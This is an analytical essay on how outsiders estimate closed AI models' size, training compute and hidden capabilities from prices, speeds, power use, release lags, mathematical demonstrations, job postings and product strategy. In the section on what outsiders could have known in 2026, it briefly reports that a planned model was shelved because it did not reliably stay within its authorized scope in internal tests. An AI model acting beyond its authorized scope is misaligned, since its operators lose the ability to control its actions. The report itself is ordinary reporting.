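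The price of a finished task is no use for estimating a model's size. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* lists the cost per task on a broad set of tests run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, with 42 billion active parameters, cost 13 cents, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, with 40 billion, cost $2.01. Judged by those figures, GLM-5.3 would seem fifteen times as large. Cost per task also depends on how many tokens a model writes, which varies widely. The preview version of Mistral Large 4 wrote 200 million to complete the tests, compared with a median of 81 million.

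Price gives a very wide range of size estimates for a closed model. Astra launched at $10 per million input tokens. That price implies about 740 billion active parameters if OpenAI charged the same per active parameter as Mistral, about 280 billion if it charged the same as DeepSeek, and 3.6 trillion if it charged only for arithmetic at the assumed H100 cost. The highest estimate is 13 times the lowest, and the true number could be below all three, because the developer of a leading model can charge a higher markup than the seller of an open one. Anthropic's price cut in November would have lowered any such estimate for its top model by a fifth.

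### Size from speed

A chip has to read a model's active weights from memory before it can use them. For a single user, this limits how fast the model can write:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes of active weights

Lautier's *Mistral Large 4* reports that the model's file is about 610 gigabytes when compressed to 4 bits per weight, and that running it takes four Nvidia B200 or B300 chips. The file uses 0.58 bytes per parameter, so the 52 billion active parameters take up about 30 gigabytes. Each B200 reads about 8 trillion bytes a second, or 32 trillion for four, which limits the model to about 1,060 tokens a second.

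Artificial Analysis measured 116 tokens a second for the preview, about 11 percent of the limit. Chips also spend time exchanging data with each other and reading the stored record of the conversation. Companies also usually serve many users at once, which makes each token cheaper but slows each user's answer.

An outsider who knew the speed and the chips, but not the size, would work backwards. At 116 tokens a second, four B200s can read at most 276 gigabytes per token, which at 4 bits is about 475 billion parameters, nine times the true number. On these assumptions, the limit is still low enough to show that the model doesn't use all of its trillion parameters for every token.

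Even this upper bound can be too low. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in one pass, so reading the weights once can produce more than one token. NVIDIA supports the technique for Mistral Large 3. A developer can also spread a model over more chips than an outsider assumes, which raises the limit.

### Price and speed together

Price and speed together give an outsider a tighter estimate of a model's size than either alone, because a company can serve a large model quickly by spending more on each token, or cheaply by making users wait. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) uses both to estimate the size of GPT-4o. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens a second for $10 per million output tokens. The older GPT-4 Turbo ran at no more than about 55 tokens a second and cost $30 per million.

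Erdil modelled how fast and how cheaply OpenAI could serve GPT-4, and scaled-down versions of it, on H200 chips costing $3 an hour. The version that best fitted GPT-4o's speed and price, after allowing for a markup, was about an eighth of GPT-4's size. He assumed that GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters in total, which OpenAI has never confirmed, and so estimated that GPT-4o has around 200 billion. He warned that this estimate could easily be off by a factor of 2.

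His estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet depended even more on the assumed markup. Anthropic served that model at around 60 tokens a second for $15, and Erdil calculated that a very well optimized system might be able to serve the full GPT-4 at that speed and price without a loss. He settled on 400 billion parameters mainly because he assumed, sensibly, that Anthropic charged well above cost. Without that assumption, that speed and price were consistent with a model more than four times as large.

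Both figures are totals, but speed and price depend mostly on active parameters. A scaled-down copy of GPT-4 has the same share of active parameters as GPT-4, but a newer design might not. Among the seven open models that Tom's Hardware lists, the active share ranges from about 3 to 6 percent, so even knowing a model's active parameters exactly would leave its total uncertain by a factor of about 2.

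Erdil also forecast, with about 80 percent confidence, that most of the next generation of models would have more parameters than GPT-4. The forecast has a probability and a rough date, but nobody outside the companies can score it because the companies have kept their models' sizes secret.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, or FLOP. If outsiders know the hardware, they can multiply four numbers:

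training compute = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes to useful work. At 40 percent utilization, 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second each perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days (7.8 million seconds).

Training compute is often easier to estimate for open models. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, three times as many as running the model, because it also requires calculating how to adjust each parameter. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which matches Epoch AI's figure.

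Epoch AI rates the precision of its estimates for most large models.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch AI's rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Low precision |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Low precision |
| Grok 3 (February 2025) | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | High precision |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Speculative |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | About 5 × 10²⁶ | "Significant uncertainty" |

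The figures for Grok are relatively good because Musk and xAI talked publicly about their chips, but even these statements leave a lot open. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million hours of H100 time and 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At 40 percent utilization, that many hours would produce only 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations. For both estimates to be right, the chips must have averaged 56 percent of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second. That would be high for such a large run, unless xAI did some of the work at lower numerical precision, which is faster.

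Training compute can also be estimated from what a company says about cost. Anthropic has suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI used this to estimate that training took between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ operations. At $2 an hour per chip and 40 percent utilization, $30 million buys about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, near the bottom of that range.

When a company discloses nothing useful about a model's training, Epoch AI estimates the training compute from the model's benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute is known, then finds the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score. To test the method, it hid the true figure for one known model at a time and estimated it from the others. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent range of 1.1 to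 5. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 times too high.

An estimate of training compute based on a model's benchmark scores can't serve as separate evidence of its capability. The estimate of 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations for Claude 3 Opus was made this way, so citing it to explain why the model was good only restates those scores.

Epoch AI doesn't apply the method to reasoning models, which score higher partly because they do more computing when they answer. Of the 33 models it lists as probably above 10²⁵ operations, 8 have no numerical estimate, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nearly all leading models now reason before they answer, so this fallback for secretive companies no longer works for the models outsiders most want to know about.

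### Evidence from data centres

Epoch AI estimated the electricity used to train Grok 4 from the run's 246 million chip-hours. An H100 chip draws up to 0.7 kilowatts. Epoch AI multiplied this by 2.03 to include other equipment, such as network switches, and by 1.2 to include cooling and power-conversion losses, which gives a peak of about 1.7 kilowatts of site power per chip. Average power during training is about three quarters of the peak, so the run used roughly 310 gigawatt-hours. At rental prices of about $2 per chip-hour, the same chip-hours cost $490 million.

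Outsiders can also work backwards from a site's power to estimate its number of chips. If the owner discloses nothing, building permits and satellite photographs help them estimate the power, because nearly all the electricity turns into heat and the site needs enough visible cooling equipment to remove it.

OpenAI has made this easier by publishing the total power of the computing it uses, and Epoch AI converted that power into an equivalent number of H100s. The table compares Epoch AI's results with those from dividing the power by 1.7 kilowatts.

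| End of year | Power, as OpenAI reported it | Power / 1.7 kilowatts | Epoch AI's estimate in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | 117,000 | 103,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | 352,000 | 386,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 gigawatts | 1.1 million | 1.7 million |

The two methods agree within about 15 percent for the first two years. By the end of 2025, simple division gives a figure about a third too low, because OpenAI had many newer chips that do more work per watt. To estimate computing capacity from power, an outsider therefore has to know which chips a site contains.

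A company's total computing power is still weak evidence about any one model. OpenAI uses the same chips to answer customers, run experiments and train several models. If it had used all its 2025 chips for one training run lasting 90 days at 40 percent utilization, the run would have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ operations, ten times Grok 4's total. The number of chips therefore limits how large a run could have been, and a company leader's claim of a run far above that limit would not be credible.

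### The closed models of 2026

A July 2026 copy of Epoch AI's summary still listed Grok 4, then a year old, as the largest known training run. In September, OpenAI said that Astra's run, on more than 100,000 GPUs, was its largest so far. It didn't give the run's duration or utilization, so outsiders have to estimate both to calculate the run's compute.

If the chips were Blackwells, each had a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. Running 100,000 of them for 60 days at 30 percent utilization gives 4 × 10²⁶ operations, and running 200,000 for 150 days at 50 percent gives 3 × 10²⁷. OpenAI's statement is compatible with both figures, which differ by a factor of 8.

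If the largest training run had kept to Epoch AI's trend and grown 5-fold a year from Grok 4's level, it would have reached about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026. Astra would be on that trend only if nearly all the unknown numbers were at the high end, but nothing OpenAI has disclosed rules that out.

### From compute to capability

Even an outsider who knew Astra's training compute exactly would still have trouble judging its ability from that figure. More compute reliably lowers log-perplexity for models trained by the same methods, but methods change quickly, and companies no longer get all of a model's ability from one large run.

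OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, was clearly better than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier, but Epoch AI concluded that its final training run probably used less compute. OpenAI had found that it could gain more from the training that follows pretraining, and competition left it little time to enlarge that stage further. Ranking the two models by the size of their final training runs would have put the weaker one first.

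The total effort behind GPT-5 was probably larger, however. OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, and much of that went on experiments that estimates of the final run leave out. Epoch AI also forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, and that forecast was correct if Astra was OpenAI's largest run.

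After releasing a preview of Mistral Large 4 on 6 October 2026, Mistral trained the model by reinforcement learning for three more weeks. Its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer, rose from 28 to 41 percent, according to Lautier. The main training had lasted roughly two months, so if Mistral used the same chips throughout, about a third more chip time raised the score by almost half. An estimate based only on the first two months would have missed that gain.

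Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a stronger one, can make the student much better than its training compute suggests, because the total leaves out the teacher's compute. Outsiders find it hard to tell when a company has done this. Erdil thought Claude 3.5 Sonnet had probably been distilled from a larger model, but Amodei later said no larger or more expensive model had been involved in its training. In Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*, Mistral said it had distilled much less than its competitors, which outsiders can't check either.

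Developers also learn to train equally good models with less compute. Estimates of the yearly gain range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold, partly because they measure different things. The low estimates come mainly from studies of how well models predict text, given the compute and data used to train them. The highest comes from estimating how little compute a later model needs to match an earlier one's capability. Critics object that some of the earlier models, such as Grok 3, used unusually large amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match them with less. Distillation may inflate this estimate further.

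This uncertainty matters more than the uncertainty about chips. A run of 10²⁶ operations with next year's methods would match a run of 3 × 10²⁶ with today's on the low estimate and 6 × 10²⁷ on the high one. After two years, the estimates differ by a factor of 400. The high rate probably can't continue for long, since four years of 60-fold annual gains would make training 13 million times as efficient.

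Mistral Large 4 also shows how much methods have improved, because an outsider who knew only its training compute would have taken it for a 2023 model. Mistral trained it on 3,800 Blackwell chips, which at 40 percent utilization would have done about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in two months. That is almost the same as Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, and the reinforcement learning in October would add at most about a third. Mistral says the model solves 93 percent of Cybench, the set of hacking problems on which the best result at the start of 2025 was 35 percent.

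## What released products show about unreleased models

The price, speed and training compute of a closed model are poor guides to what it can do. Testing a product is much better, and normally gives a lower bound on what its maker has. If customers can get the product to repair a piece of software, its maker must have a model that can do so. The maker usually has a better one too, because it starts work on the next model before it starts selling the current one.

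A released product sets a lower bound on what its maker's models can do only if those models do all the work. Tesla's first robotaxis carried safety monitors, so a safe trip didn't show that the car would have arrived safely without one. Some companies build products on models they rent from other companies, and those products show what the supplier's models can do.

How far a company is ahead of its own released models depends largely on the release lag, the time between the company having a model internally and the public being able to use it. The lag could start when pretraining ends or when staff start using the model, and it could end when a few approved organizations get access or when everyone who pays does. Outsiders rarely learn the start date, so they can usually measure only a minimum lag, from the first public evidence of the model to the day they can use it.

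### What outsiders could have known in 2026

METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and published its estimates in May. Anthropic did not put the model on general sale. Anyone who judged Anthropic's capability in March by Claude Opus 4.6, which it was then selling, would have badly underestimated it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz judges the jump between the two models to be equal to several release cycles. By May at the latest, an outsider could have known that Anthropic had had a stronger model than the ones it sold for about two months.

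In June, Anthropic published a joint system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. From then on, outsiders could infer that a model may be able to do a task it refuses.

Anthropic's August risk report, which covered events up to 15 July, disclosed a further model, called Model 2, and described it as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". The company intends to use Model 2 only internally, so no future product launch will reveal it. Mowshowitz suggests that it may be too specialized, too capable or too dangerous to sell.

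OpenAI disclosed GPT-6 Astra a week before it raised the alarm about the model's hacking ability. On 1 August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced that an internal version of "our next major model" had solved ten problems on which nobody had made progress for at least a decade. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI published a 249-page manuscript and complete proofs of all ten in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Outsiders could therefore have inferred on 1 August that OpenAI had a model capable of mathematical research, and on 7 August that it might also be dangerously good at hacking. They still couldn't tell how much better it was than existing models, as Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. OpenAI began the rollout on 3 September, at least 33 days after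 it had the model.

On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. An outsider could infer that OpenAI had a successor within a month of launching Astra, but not how capable the successor was. GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale on 17 November, so the missing October release was not a sign of stalled progress.

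Another OpenAI model has been announced but not yet released. On 8 September, the company said that an unnamed internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize. On 6 October, it published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) described that model as not yet public on 29 November, 82 days after the first announcement.

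### How much a lag hides

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks, has been rising by about 15 points a year at the frontier. If a leading company's hidden models improve at the same rate, then

hidden gain = yearly rise × lag in years = 15 × 4/12 = 5 points

for a lag of four months. That is a third of a year's progress. By the same rule, Astra's 33 days hid about 1.4 points and the mathematics model's 82 days about 3.4, though both are minimums because both models existed before OpenAI announced them. The rule suits only companies at the frontier. A company whose products trail by 10 points may have a hidden model that is still worse than what its rivals sell.

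Progress is also uneven. Suppose that 5 of the year's 15 points arrive steadily and the other 10 arrive in two jumps of 5. A four-month lag then hides 1.7 points if it contains no jump, 6.7 if it contains one and 11.7 if it contains both. The average is still 5, but an outsider who expected 5 would always be too high or too low.

An average score can also miss the ability that matters. On Anthropic's version of the index, Model 2 is only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. But on Anthropic's test of how well a model could substitute for its researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent and Mythos 5 only 50.3. The older Mythos Preview had scored 54.8, so a newer model can be worse at something than its predecessor.

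Safety delays make the estimate worse, because the most capable models are likely to wait longest. Suppose three quarters of a company's models wait two months and the remaining quarter, which alarm its safety testers, wait eight. The average wait is 3.5 months. Although only a quarter of the models are alarming, a model waiting on a random day has a 57 percent chance (0.25 × 8 / 3.5) of being one of them, and these are the models outsiders would most like to know about.

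Some abilities stay hidden because they cost too much to sell. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI says it spent millions of dollars on computing for its attempt at the Millennium Prize Problems, which include Navier–Stokes. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that two mathematicians who had been working on Navier–Stokes put the figure for that problem at about $15 million. An average result in the October release took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, which *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly values at $100 to $1,000. If both figures are right, Navier–Stokes cost at least 15,000 times as much as an average result. Few customers would pay that for one answer, so companies don't need to offer it in a product.

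Scarce chips have a similar effect. Wiblin found that the cost of renting an H100 chip rose by 50 percent between December 2025 and July 2026. If a new model needs four times as many chips per customer as the old one, a company with no spare chips would have to drop three other customers for each one it moved to the new model. It therefore has reason to hold the model back unless people will pay more than four times as much.

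A product can also leave out an ability on purpose, as Astra does with advanced hacking for ordinary customers. Outsiders then can't infer anything about that ability from a short lag, because it stays secret after the release. Most of these failures make the estimate of 5 points too low, at least for the abilities that companies consider dangerous or expensive.

### Demonstrations and products

A released product is better evidence than a demonstration, mainly because the audience can choose the test. In December 2023, Google published a video in which its Gemini model seemed to respond immediately to speech and live video. Google later told Bloomberg that it had given the model still images and written prompts. The model may well have produced the answers, but Google did not have a product that worked as the video showed.

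In October 2025, OpenAI manager Kevin Weil overstated what GPT-5 had done when he wrote that it had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", which are questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, explained that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. OpenAI's researchers deleted most of their posts and admitted the mistake. Searching the literature that well is useful, but it is a different ability from proving something new.

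Honest demonstrations can also mislead if staff choose which results to show. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten unpublished research problems from leading mathematicians. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that people had picked the best attempts on some problems and used ChatGPT to help with checking, and that the process was not a clean test. Suppose a model solves a given problem in 10 percent of attempts. Staff who run it 20 times have an 88 percent chance of getting at least one correct solution to show (1 − 0.9²⁰), while a customer who asks once has a 10 percent chance of getting one.

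Such a demonstration still shows what the model can do with 20 attempts and a reliable way to judge them. If software can check the attempts, as Lean does for formal proofs, anyone can buy the same result for 20 times the price of one attempt. But some of the ability comes from the expert if only a leading expert can judge them.

Staff can also choose the problems. OpenAI said that each of Astra's ten solutions cost less than $2,000 in tokens, but Willison (2026) noticed that it did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. For the October release, OpenAI did disclose that it had posed about 4,000 problems, which produced 372 families of related results, or about one for every 11 problems. If failures cost as much as successes, Leech and colleagues' range of $100 to $1,000 becomes about $1,100 to $11,000 per published result.

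Human guidance is harder to price. Willison also writes that Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens to have Mythos Preview look for weaknesses in cryptography, with prompts telling it to ignore "low hanging fruit". People who know which findings are trivial can give that instruction and check that the model follows it. A customer without that knowledge might spend the same amount and get worse results.

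### Checking the 722 manuscripts

The October manuscripts let outsiders test an unreleased model's work. OpenAI withdrew three of them within a day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others. The share withdrawn, 0.4 percent of the 722, doesn't measure the error rate, because most of the manuscripts have had few readers.

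Nobody seems to have published a count of the results mathematicians have confirmed since then. On 29 November, Infobae still gave the early October figures of three withdrawals and Lean proofs for about 42 percent of the main results. That is about 156 of the 372, which leaves about 216 that depend on human readers. Mowshowitz notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that none of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof.

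A Lean proof guarantees that the conclusion follows from the premises, but people still have to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet checked this for the release. The Navier–Stokes proof shows why such checks matter. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code does not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution and the paper describes something else.

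Experts have made slow progress with the rest. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately, has a Lean proof, but Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the day after the release, that apparently no human had understood it. A proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture was still unchecked in late November, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article.

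OpenAI's release includes a claimed proof of a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, announced a proof of the full hypothesis made with Claude. 72news.ru, citing another Russian outlet, reports that researchers have verified it. If the full hypothesis has been proved, the weaker statement is also true, even if OpenAI's proof has a gap.

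Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable and some to contain serious errors. Readers can judge the model before every result has been checked. If only the formally proved results are correct, the model made progress on about 4 percent of the problems it attempted, which is well over a hundred open problems. If all the results are correct, the figure is about 9 percent. By OpenAI's count, 63 percent of the 372 results are full solutions and another 27 percent cover special cases.

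### Marketing or early warning

Critics regard announcements like these as advertising that nobody can verify. Information Age points out that research-level mathematics may persuade people that OpenAI is close to AGI, which would help its planned share sale at a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland said people should treat claims that one agent solved a problem in a single attempt as "unverified" until OpenAI releases the model and others replicate its results.

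An independent advisory group of mathematicians had urged companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing behind each result. OpenAI gave an average figure for computing, released prompts for only ten results, and did not name the model. Engadget wrote that the group had confirmed the breakthroughs, but IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group has not endorsed them.

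The other side can point to a fairly good record.

| Claim about an unreleased OpenAI model | What followed |
|---|---|
| July 2025: gold-medal standard at the mathematics olympiad | Later internal models solved research problems |
| February 2026: six of the ten First Proof problems | OpenAI retracted one; it considers at least five likely correct |
| May 2026: disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture | Complete Lean proof |
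| 1 August 2026: ten problems open for a decade or more | Complete Lean proofs; Astra on sale a month later |
| 8 September 2026: Navier–Stokes | Lean proof, which does not match the paper |
| 6 October 2026: 372 families of results | Three manuscripts withdrawn; Lean proofs for about 42 percent |

Outsiders could check part of OpenAI's olympiad claim, even though the model was unreleased. OpenAI said that an experimental model, not the forthcoming GPT-5, had reached the gold-medal standard. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, a blog post published at the time, objected that the company had given few details and that the result needed independent verification. This was reasonable, since OpenAI had arranged the grading itself. But the company also published the proofs, so other mathematicians could read them. The model scored 35 out of 42, with full marks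 on five of the six problems and "no answer" to the hardest.

The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough might also mean AI is getting better* reports that OpenAI planned to let mathematicians test its olympiad model but expected the underlying improvements to take several more months to reach commercial products. In October 2025, three months after the olympiad, OpenAI staff were mistaking GPT-5's literature searches for new mathematics. An internal model attempted First Proof in February 2026, and in May another disproved the unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman had once tried and failed to disprove it, and plby has published the formal proof in *Erdos90*. By September 2026, OpenAI was selling a model that had produced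 new results on old problems. OpenAI's July 2025 claim was therefore a good indication of what its products could do about a year later, though it described the next product poorly.

This record comes entirely from mathematics, where a company can publish a result without publishing the model. If a chief executive says that an unreleased agent can do an accountant's job, outsiders have no equivalent of a proof to check. Even in mathematics, they can check the proof but not how much help the model had. The two mathematicians working on Navier–Stokes alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas, which OpenAI denies. If they are right, the proof is still valid, but it is weaker evidence of what the model can do alone.

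OpenAI's descriptions of its results have been less reliable than the results. On 26 October, it announced that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, on which much of particle physics rests, exists in the strict mathematical sense. It shared the 1,147-page proof with five physicists but did not publish it. The physicists said on 10 November that they were satisfied, after checking that the Lean code matched the problem, but they did not claim to fully understand the written proof. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the prize problem, called the result a "very important milestone", according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

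*The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on a blog hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department, objects that the official statement explicitly excludes this weak kind of existence proof unless it also establishes further properties of the theory. OpenAI had also claimed a "completion" of the Standard Model, physicists' account of the known particles. When the committee released the remaining documents later in November, a second post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, pointed out that the theory they contain has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles mass. The Lean code and these objections can both be correct if OpenAI proved a real result but announced a larger one. Critics had to wait about a month for the documents they needed to show the difference.

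## What hiring, spending and product choices show

AI companies choose which results to announce and how to describe them. Their hiring, contracts and product decisions are harder to fake than an announcement because they cost money, but they are also harder to interpret because a company can have several reasons for each one.

An outsider can try to infer three things from a company's actions: what its systems can do now, what its leaders expect them to do later, and what limits its business. Suppose a company hires fifty engineers to help customers install its AI agents. The agents may be too unreliable to work without help, or the leaders may expect them to stay unreliable for years. It may also be that the agents work well, but customers' security departments take months to give them access to any files. Anyone who cites the hiring as proof that the agents are weak has to rule out that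 last explanation.

The work a company trusts its own models to do is the best evidence of their present ability. Mint, citing Anthropic's S-1, reports that Claude wrote 90 percent of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, a year after the deadline in Amodei's forecast. This figure is better evidence than a demonstration because Anthropic has to deal with any errors in that code. The company also reported that its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. It had put the figure for its typical engineer at 8 times in the second quarter. Both could be right if a few engineers who run many agents raise the average far above the typical figure, but neither measures how useful the code was.

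### Job postings

Companies keep their strategies secret, but they publish their job openings. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, written for Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) analysed data from early March 2026 on openings at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind.

| Share of open positions | Anthropic, a year earlier | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, a year earlier | OpenAI, March 2026 |
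|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and related work | 17% | 31% | 18% | 28% |
| Part of that: helping customers adopt AI | 5% | 11% | 11% | 17% |
| Research | Not reported | 12% | Not reported | 7% |

The share of jobs in sales rose by 14 percentage points at Anthropic and 10 at OpenAI. Technical jobs helping customers adopt AI account for 6 points of the rise at each company. Denain and Hutcheson conclude that customers were struggling to make full use of the products. This is some evidence that in March 2026 the products could not simply take over an employee's job, though even a system that could would need accounts, permissions and access to data.

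Denain and Hutcheson warn that job openings don't show how many people already do that work at a company. A single listing might also lead to one hire, ten or none, which matters a lot for research. OpenAI's 21 openings in chip design were 3 percent of its total, which implies roughly 700 openings, about 50 of them in research and nearly 200 in sales. If each research listing led to ten hires and each sales listing to one, OpenAI would be hiring more than twice as many researchers as salespeople.

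Research can also shrink as a share of a company's job openings while the number of research openings grows. If a company went from 200 openings with 20 percent in research to 500 with 12 percent, its research openings would have grown from 40 to 60.

Some differences between companies' job listings reflect only who employs the workers. DeepMind advertises few sales jobs because Google's existing sales staff sell Gemini. xAI had 27 openings for work on human-made training data, which the other companies also use but mostly buy from outside suppliers.

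Even an accurate count of research jobs would be hard to interpret. A company might hire few researchers because it cares more about selling, because it spends its research money on chips, or because its AI now does part of the research. The last reason would suggest more capable AI, so a low count could be evidence for or against greater capability.

Job openings are most informative about new kinds of product. OpenAI was hiring 15 people for a portable device with a camera that would run AI models on its own chip, and seven for robotics. It also had two openings for social products and one for a platform that would match people with employers. Anthropic seemed to be focusing on improving its existing products.

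### The argument from product choices

Some sceptics draw a much larger conclusion from such choices. They argue that a company whose leaders expected human-level AI within a few years would not hire salespeople, build an advertising business or pay to train its models in one office skill after another. The argument has four premises:

1. A system with human-level ability would learn a new job by doing it, as people do.
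2. Once such a system exists, sales teams, advertising businesses and separately trained skills will be worth little.
3. Companies don't pay for things that they expect to be worth little soon.
4. AI companies are paying for these things.

So their leaders don't expect human-level AI soon.

The best-known version of this argument is Dwarkesh Patel's. Developers buy or build environments for reinforcement learning, such as an imitation website or a set of spreadsheet tasks, and Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of companies that make them. He argues that if models will soon "learn on the job in a self directed way", all this training is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not imminent. He takes the spending on environments as a hint that developers themselves expect models to keep generalizing poorly, which means doing badly at tasks unlike the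 ones they practised. He still calls himself "explosively bullish in the long term" about AI.

The job postings support his description of what the companies do. Denain and Hutcheson found that Anthropic was hiring for one team that builds environments and manages outside suppliers, and for another that builds very realistic settings for long tasks. OpenAI was hiring researchers to develop training methods that use simulators and self-play, in which a model practises against itself.

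Companies often pay for things that will soon lose their value, if the purchase pays for itself first, so the premise that they don't is the weakest one. Suppose a salesperson costs $40,000 a month and brings in enough business within six months to cover two years' pay. A leader who expects AI to take over the job in two years should still hire that person today, especially if the extra revenue pays for the chips the better AI needs. Similarly, a training environment that costs $1 million and improves Claude's work with spreadsheets would recover its price by raising Anthropic's quarterly revenue by 0.006 percent.

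A purchase is therefore a good test of leaders' expectations only if it would pay off after they expect human-level AI to arrive. OpenAI's consumer device and its chips meet that condition, but both could be worth more in a world with human-level AI. An advertising business also takes years to build, but people would presumably still buy things after human-level AI arrived. The jobs platform fits the sceptics' argument best, because it would be worth much less if employers needed few people, but OpenAI had advertised only one position for it.

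Defenders of the companies also reply that adoption lags behind ability. A bank may take years to let even a very good AI system approve loans, so salespeople and adoption engineers would remain useful for some time. Patel rejects this. One chapter of the recorded version, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), is titled "Economic diffusion lag is cope", meaning that the lag is a comforting excuse. There is a good argument for his view. A system that could work like an employee should be easier to take on than a person, since it could read all of a company's files in minutes and the company could copy it once it worked well. But this applies less where a regulator must approve the system or a customer insists on dealing with a person. It also doesn't apply to a system that is very able but occasionally makes serious mistakes, which is closer to what companies sell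 now.

Leaders may also be hedging. A chief executive who sees a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2028 still needs a company that will survive if it doesn't come, and that is reason enough to hire salespeople. The people who approve the hiring may also not share the chief executive's views on AI. Anthropic's founders seem to hedge with their own money. According to Mint, each of the seven planned to sell about $250 million of shares in the public offering. If they were certain that powerful AI would soon multiply the company's value, they would have a reason to wait. However, they have also pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, and anyone whose wealth is nearly all in one company has good reason to sell some of it.

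The most direct reply to Patel is that narrow training may be the quickest route to general skill. Models became good at language in general after training on many kinds of text. Practice on thousands of specific tasks might likewise teach a model to plan, check its work and recover from mistakes in tasks it has never seen. Another reply is that a company might need to train only a few skills, mainly coding and research, and then have that system invent a better way of learning. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem researchers have failed to solve for decades.

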